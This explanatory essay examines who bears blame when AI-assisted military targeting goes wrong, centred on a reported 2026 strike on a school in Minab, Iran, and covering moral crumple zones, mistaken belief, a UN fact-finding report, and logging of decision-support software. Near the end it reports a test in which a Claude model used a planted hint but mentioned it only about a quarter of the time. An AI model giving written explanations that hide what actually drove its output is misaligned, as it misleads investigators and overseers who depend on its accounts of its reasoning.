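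When five people share responsibility for an error, each may deserve more than a fifth of the blame. Two burglars who carry a safe out together are both guilty of stealing all of it. But people in a targeting process usually haven't agreed to do wrong together, and some could do far more than others to prevent an error. A general who removed three of the five checks to save time may deserve more blame than the two people left to do the checking.

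State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to find a guilty individual. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The state must still have broken a rule, so the label "liability without fault", which writers sometimes use, is only partly right. Whether a state breached its duty to take feasible precautions depends on whether its forces did enough. If they did everything feasible and were honestly mistaken, the state may owe the victims nothing under existing law.

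In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had acted wilfully. Governments could extend the idea to targeting software. This would help victims' families and give armies a financial reason to reduce errors, although a rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. The payments also wouldn't establish who acted wrongly.

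### The moral crumple zone

Philosophers worry that nobody will take the blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that it will fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 article, she described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In such a zone, the nearest human operator is blamed when a whole system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its designers.

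One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those errors. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and had then returned control to them in an emergency.

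In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The person at the wheel had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so were the people at Uber responsible for those design decisions.

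Some experimental evidence supports Elish's concern. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues told participants about crashes in which a human driver and an automated car had both made a mistake. Participants blamed the car less than the driver.

An analyst who approves a target has little chance of catching an old record if her commander gave her 72 seconds and a screen that didn't show how old the data was. Although she is the obvious person to blame, investigators should ask what she could have found out in that time and whether she could have refused without being punished. The design of the system doesn't excuse her if a drone feed in front of her showed children in the yard and she didn't look.

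Blaming the software can protect people in a similar way. A headline that AI killed the children in Minab draws attention away from those who kept the database, cut the staff or set the pace. By contrast, the American military's internal inquiry reportedly attributed the misidentification to a common human error rather than to the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether investigators can separate human error from the systems used in targeting, since these affect how people process intelligence and make decisions.

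### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

The law of war has long made allowances for commanders who are wrong about the facts. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they didn't. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on this charge. It judged his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time, and held that a faulty conclusion wasn't necessarily criminal.

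How much an honest mistake excuses depends on the accusation. If a crime requires an intention to attack civilians, someone who fired on a school that she sincerely believed was a barracks isn't guilty of it, even if the belief was foolish. If recklessness is enough, she may be guilty because she fired despite knowing there was a substantial risk that she was wrong. If the accusation is that her army failed to verify the target, her sincerity matters much less than whether the army did what was feasible.

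*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that the United States regards an attack as lawful if the attacker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. A sincere but negligent belief doesn't make the attack lawful, though it may reduce or remove the attacker's personal guilt. It is hard to decide when a belief that came from a machine is reasonable.

Suppose a lieutenant's detector reports an incoming drone. The army tested the detector in the same area last month, told her how often it was wrong, and gave her no other way to check its reports in the 30 seconds available. She can reasonably rely on it unless she knows that a software update last night caused a dozen false alarms, or can see through the window that the reported drone is a flock of geese.

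A lieutenant can't test the detector herself, so she has to rely on her superiors' assurance that someone has tested it, and they need good grounds for giving that assurance. Kumar cites legal commentary that a precaution beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a very senior one, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command. In the same strike, it can therefore be reasonable for the lieutenant to rely on the software and unreasonable for the general who issued it untested.

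The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 may have been reasonable to trust the system, given what the army had taught them, while the training itself was unreasonable.

The excuse that nobody could have expected a mistake also gets weaker each time the mistake happens. Orenstein notes that American forces reportedly relied on an outdated map when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. By 2026, that precedent already made it hard for a commander who hit a building because of an old record to use this excuse, and it will be harder after Minab.

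### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike on the school was a war crime. In its report (A/HRC/63/61), the mission also accuses Iran's government of committing crimes against humanity against its own people. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the mission can't try anyone.

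The UN mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com that quotes the mission's report, says the mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It believed American forces had aimed at the school building without properly verifying what the building was. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective".

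A failure to verify can be merely negligent, so the UN mission needed a further finding to conclude that there had been a war crime. It described the failure as "beyond mere negligence" and said that the United States had acted wilfully, in a sense that includes recklessness. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

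Awareness separates recklessness from negligence, and it is the most disputable part of the reasoning. A reckless officer realises that a building may be a school and attacks anyway, while a negligent one doesn't realise it but should. The reported finding attributes this awareness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person had it. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 didn't choose the target, and the officers who set the coordinates reportedly had only the old record. Their combined knowledge may show that the state failed, but it doesn't make any one of them reckless.

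Prosecutors might argue that senior officers knew in general that target records go out of date. Suppose planners know that one entry in 100 on a list of 1,000 buildings is wrong, but not which ones. If they attack the whole list, they can be almost certain of hitting a wrong building, though the risk for any one building is only 1 per cent. A court might therefore call the risk substantial if it considered the whole campaign, but not if it considered only the school. If the records could easily have been checked, taking the risk would be harder to justify, but that wouldn't show that anyone had been aware of the risk.

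The mission's account of the intelligence also differs from most earlier reports, which describe an old database entry. According to AsiaOne, the mission says the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts could both be true if planners believed the commander was in a compound whose boundaries they had wrong. The difference matters for blame because, if planners had fresh intelligence about a person, they had a recent reason to look closely at the site, though perhaps also less time to do it.

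The mission asked the United States for information and tried to meet its officials, but received no response, according to Lotz. It therefore reached its conclusions about what American officers knew without an account from the officers themselves. After the report came out, the White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly called it baseless and criticised the UN Human Rights Council, according to Astro Awani's *White House tolak laporan PBB dakwa AS mungkin lakukan jenayah perang* (2026), a Malaysian news report. President Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", which may be true but doesn't answer an accusation of recklessness.

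### Where the lawyers differ

Orenstein, who wrote in March before the mission reported, thought a war-crimes conviction unlikely on the facts then known. He relied mainly on the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The statute makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and it generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. If everyone involved believed that the school was part of a naval base, they didn't intend to attack a school.

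Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argued in April that recklessness can be enough. She cites both the Red Cross's study of customary law and judgments of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, including the judgment against General Galić, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. But she acknowledges that scholars disagree and that the American military generally understands "willfully" to mean deliberately. On 2 April, more than 100 experts based in America jointly said that the strike probably violated humanitarian law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

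Part of the disagreement is about which crime to consider. The Rome Statute doesn't list indiscriminate attacks as a separate offence, but the Red Cross's study does, in almost the same words the mission used. Indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, so the label can apply to a missile that hit the building it was aimed at. It is slightly awkward, though, because many people would expect it to describe scattered shelling. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

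Orenstein also doubts that command responsibility applies, because a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under the Rome Statute, that test applies to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. The greater obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates, and an honest mistake about the school may not be one.

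Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. The charge applies only to service members, so it couldn't be brought against a civilian intelligence analyst, a software contractor or a defence secretary. Prosecutors would also have to identify a specific person who failed to update or check the record, and Orenstein thinks the evidence points to a systemic failure.

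Past practice suggests prosecutions are unlikely. Kumar reports that American personnel received only minimal discipline after the strike on the Kunduz hospital. The military found that some of them had broken the rules but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court would normally need one of them to accept its jurisdiction.

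The sources agree much more that the failure to verify was itself unlawful. Orenstein, Kumar and the mission all point out that the building was fixed and had been publicly visible as a school for years, so a check was clearly feasible. If the reported facts are right, that failure is enough to make the state responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the quick clarity people want after an attack kills civilians.

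AI doesn't change these legal tests much, but it widens the range of people whose conduct matters. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because such systems can also amplify existing failures. If Maven took in the old record and presented the school as a recommended target, the people who connected Maven to that database without a check may bear some responsibility, even though the software made no new error.

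### What the records would have to show

Three missiles struck the school, according to Orenstein. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Someone who saw the effects of the first strike and allowed the others to continue would bear a quite different responsibility from an officer who had launched all three before any hit. Only the military's records can show which happened.

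Records matter even more when software sits between the evidence and the decision. Suppose an army bombs a clinic that its database lists as a barracks, and that software had detected the conflict with a public map. Three different logs could lie behind the same strike:

| What the log shows | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The warning appeared alone, and the officer dismissed it in four seconds | The officer |
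| A ranking rule hid the warning from her | Whoever chose or approved the rule |
| The warning was one of 300 that she had to clear in an hour | The commander who set the workload |

Without the log, investigators in all three cases would know only that an officer had approved a wrong strike, and the officer would be the easiest person to blame.

To tell such cases apart, an army has to save what was on the screen as well as what was in the database. The log should record the software version, its threshold, the dates of its sources, who opened each item, for how long, and what they did next. It should also include rejected recommendations. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether an officer who approved a wrong target usually examined them carefully or approved everything.

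Even a full log leaves some questions open. Investigators established from the Vincennes's tapes that the airliner was climbing, but not why a crewman had reported that it was descending. A log can show that an officer kept a file open for five minutes, but not how closely she read it, and if she knows that the army measures the time, she may leave the file open while she does something else. Armies also control their own logs and have reasons to keep them secret, so outside investigators may never see them.

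Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend logging and readable records of a model's reasoning, but that reasoning may be incomplete. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a Claude model that had used a planted hint to answer a question mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but investigators shouldn't assume that a written explanation shows what caused the output.

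They also want the military to name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates the target. This would make it harder for everyone involved to shift the blame to someone else. But if the army names a captain who can't slow the process or see the sources, it will have formally created a moral crumple zone before the first strike. The named person needs the authority to stop an attack and enough time to find out whether there is a reason to stop it.

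### Do the rules cover decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim that Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't extend to decision-support systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. The directive's January 2023 text largely supports their claim. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only lists suspected fighters for an analyst to read seems to fall outside it.

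The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system complicates this. Such a system engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may use autonomy to identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and rank those selected. Maven performs similar functions and can send a fire order to the artillery's own command system. A lawyer could argue that the software and the guns together are a semi-autonomous weapon system, which would fit Probasco's view that Maven is a weapons system. Another could reply that Maven is a separate intelligence and planning tool that serves many weapons.

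Even if the directive did cover Maven, the effect might be modest. The directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much time or information an operator needs. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review by senior officials that many new autonomous weapons must pass. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to amend the directive to explicitly require careful human review of each AI-generated target and legal review of the systems themselves. The law of war applies in any case, so an army can't avoid its duty to verify a target by classifying its software as a planning tool.

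International talks have also focused on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, and a group of experts has worked on a draft text. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Rules from these talks might not cover decision-support systems. The working definition negotiators discussed in 2025 covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A system that waits for a person's approval would fall outside such a definition, even if that person has 20 seconds to decide and no independent evidence. If governments based rules on it, an army could exempt a system by adding an "approve" button.
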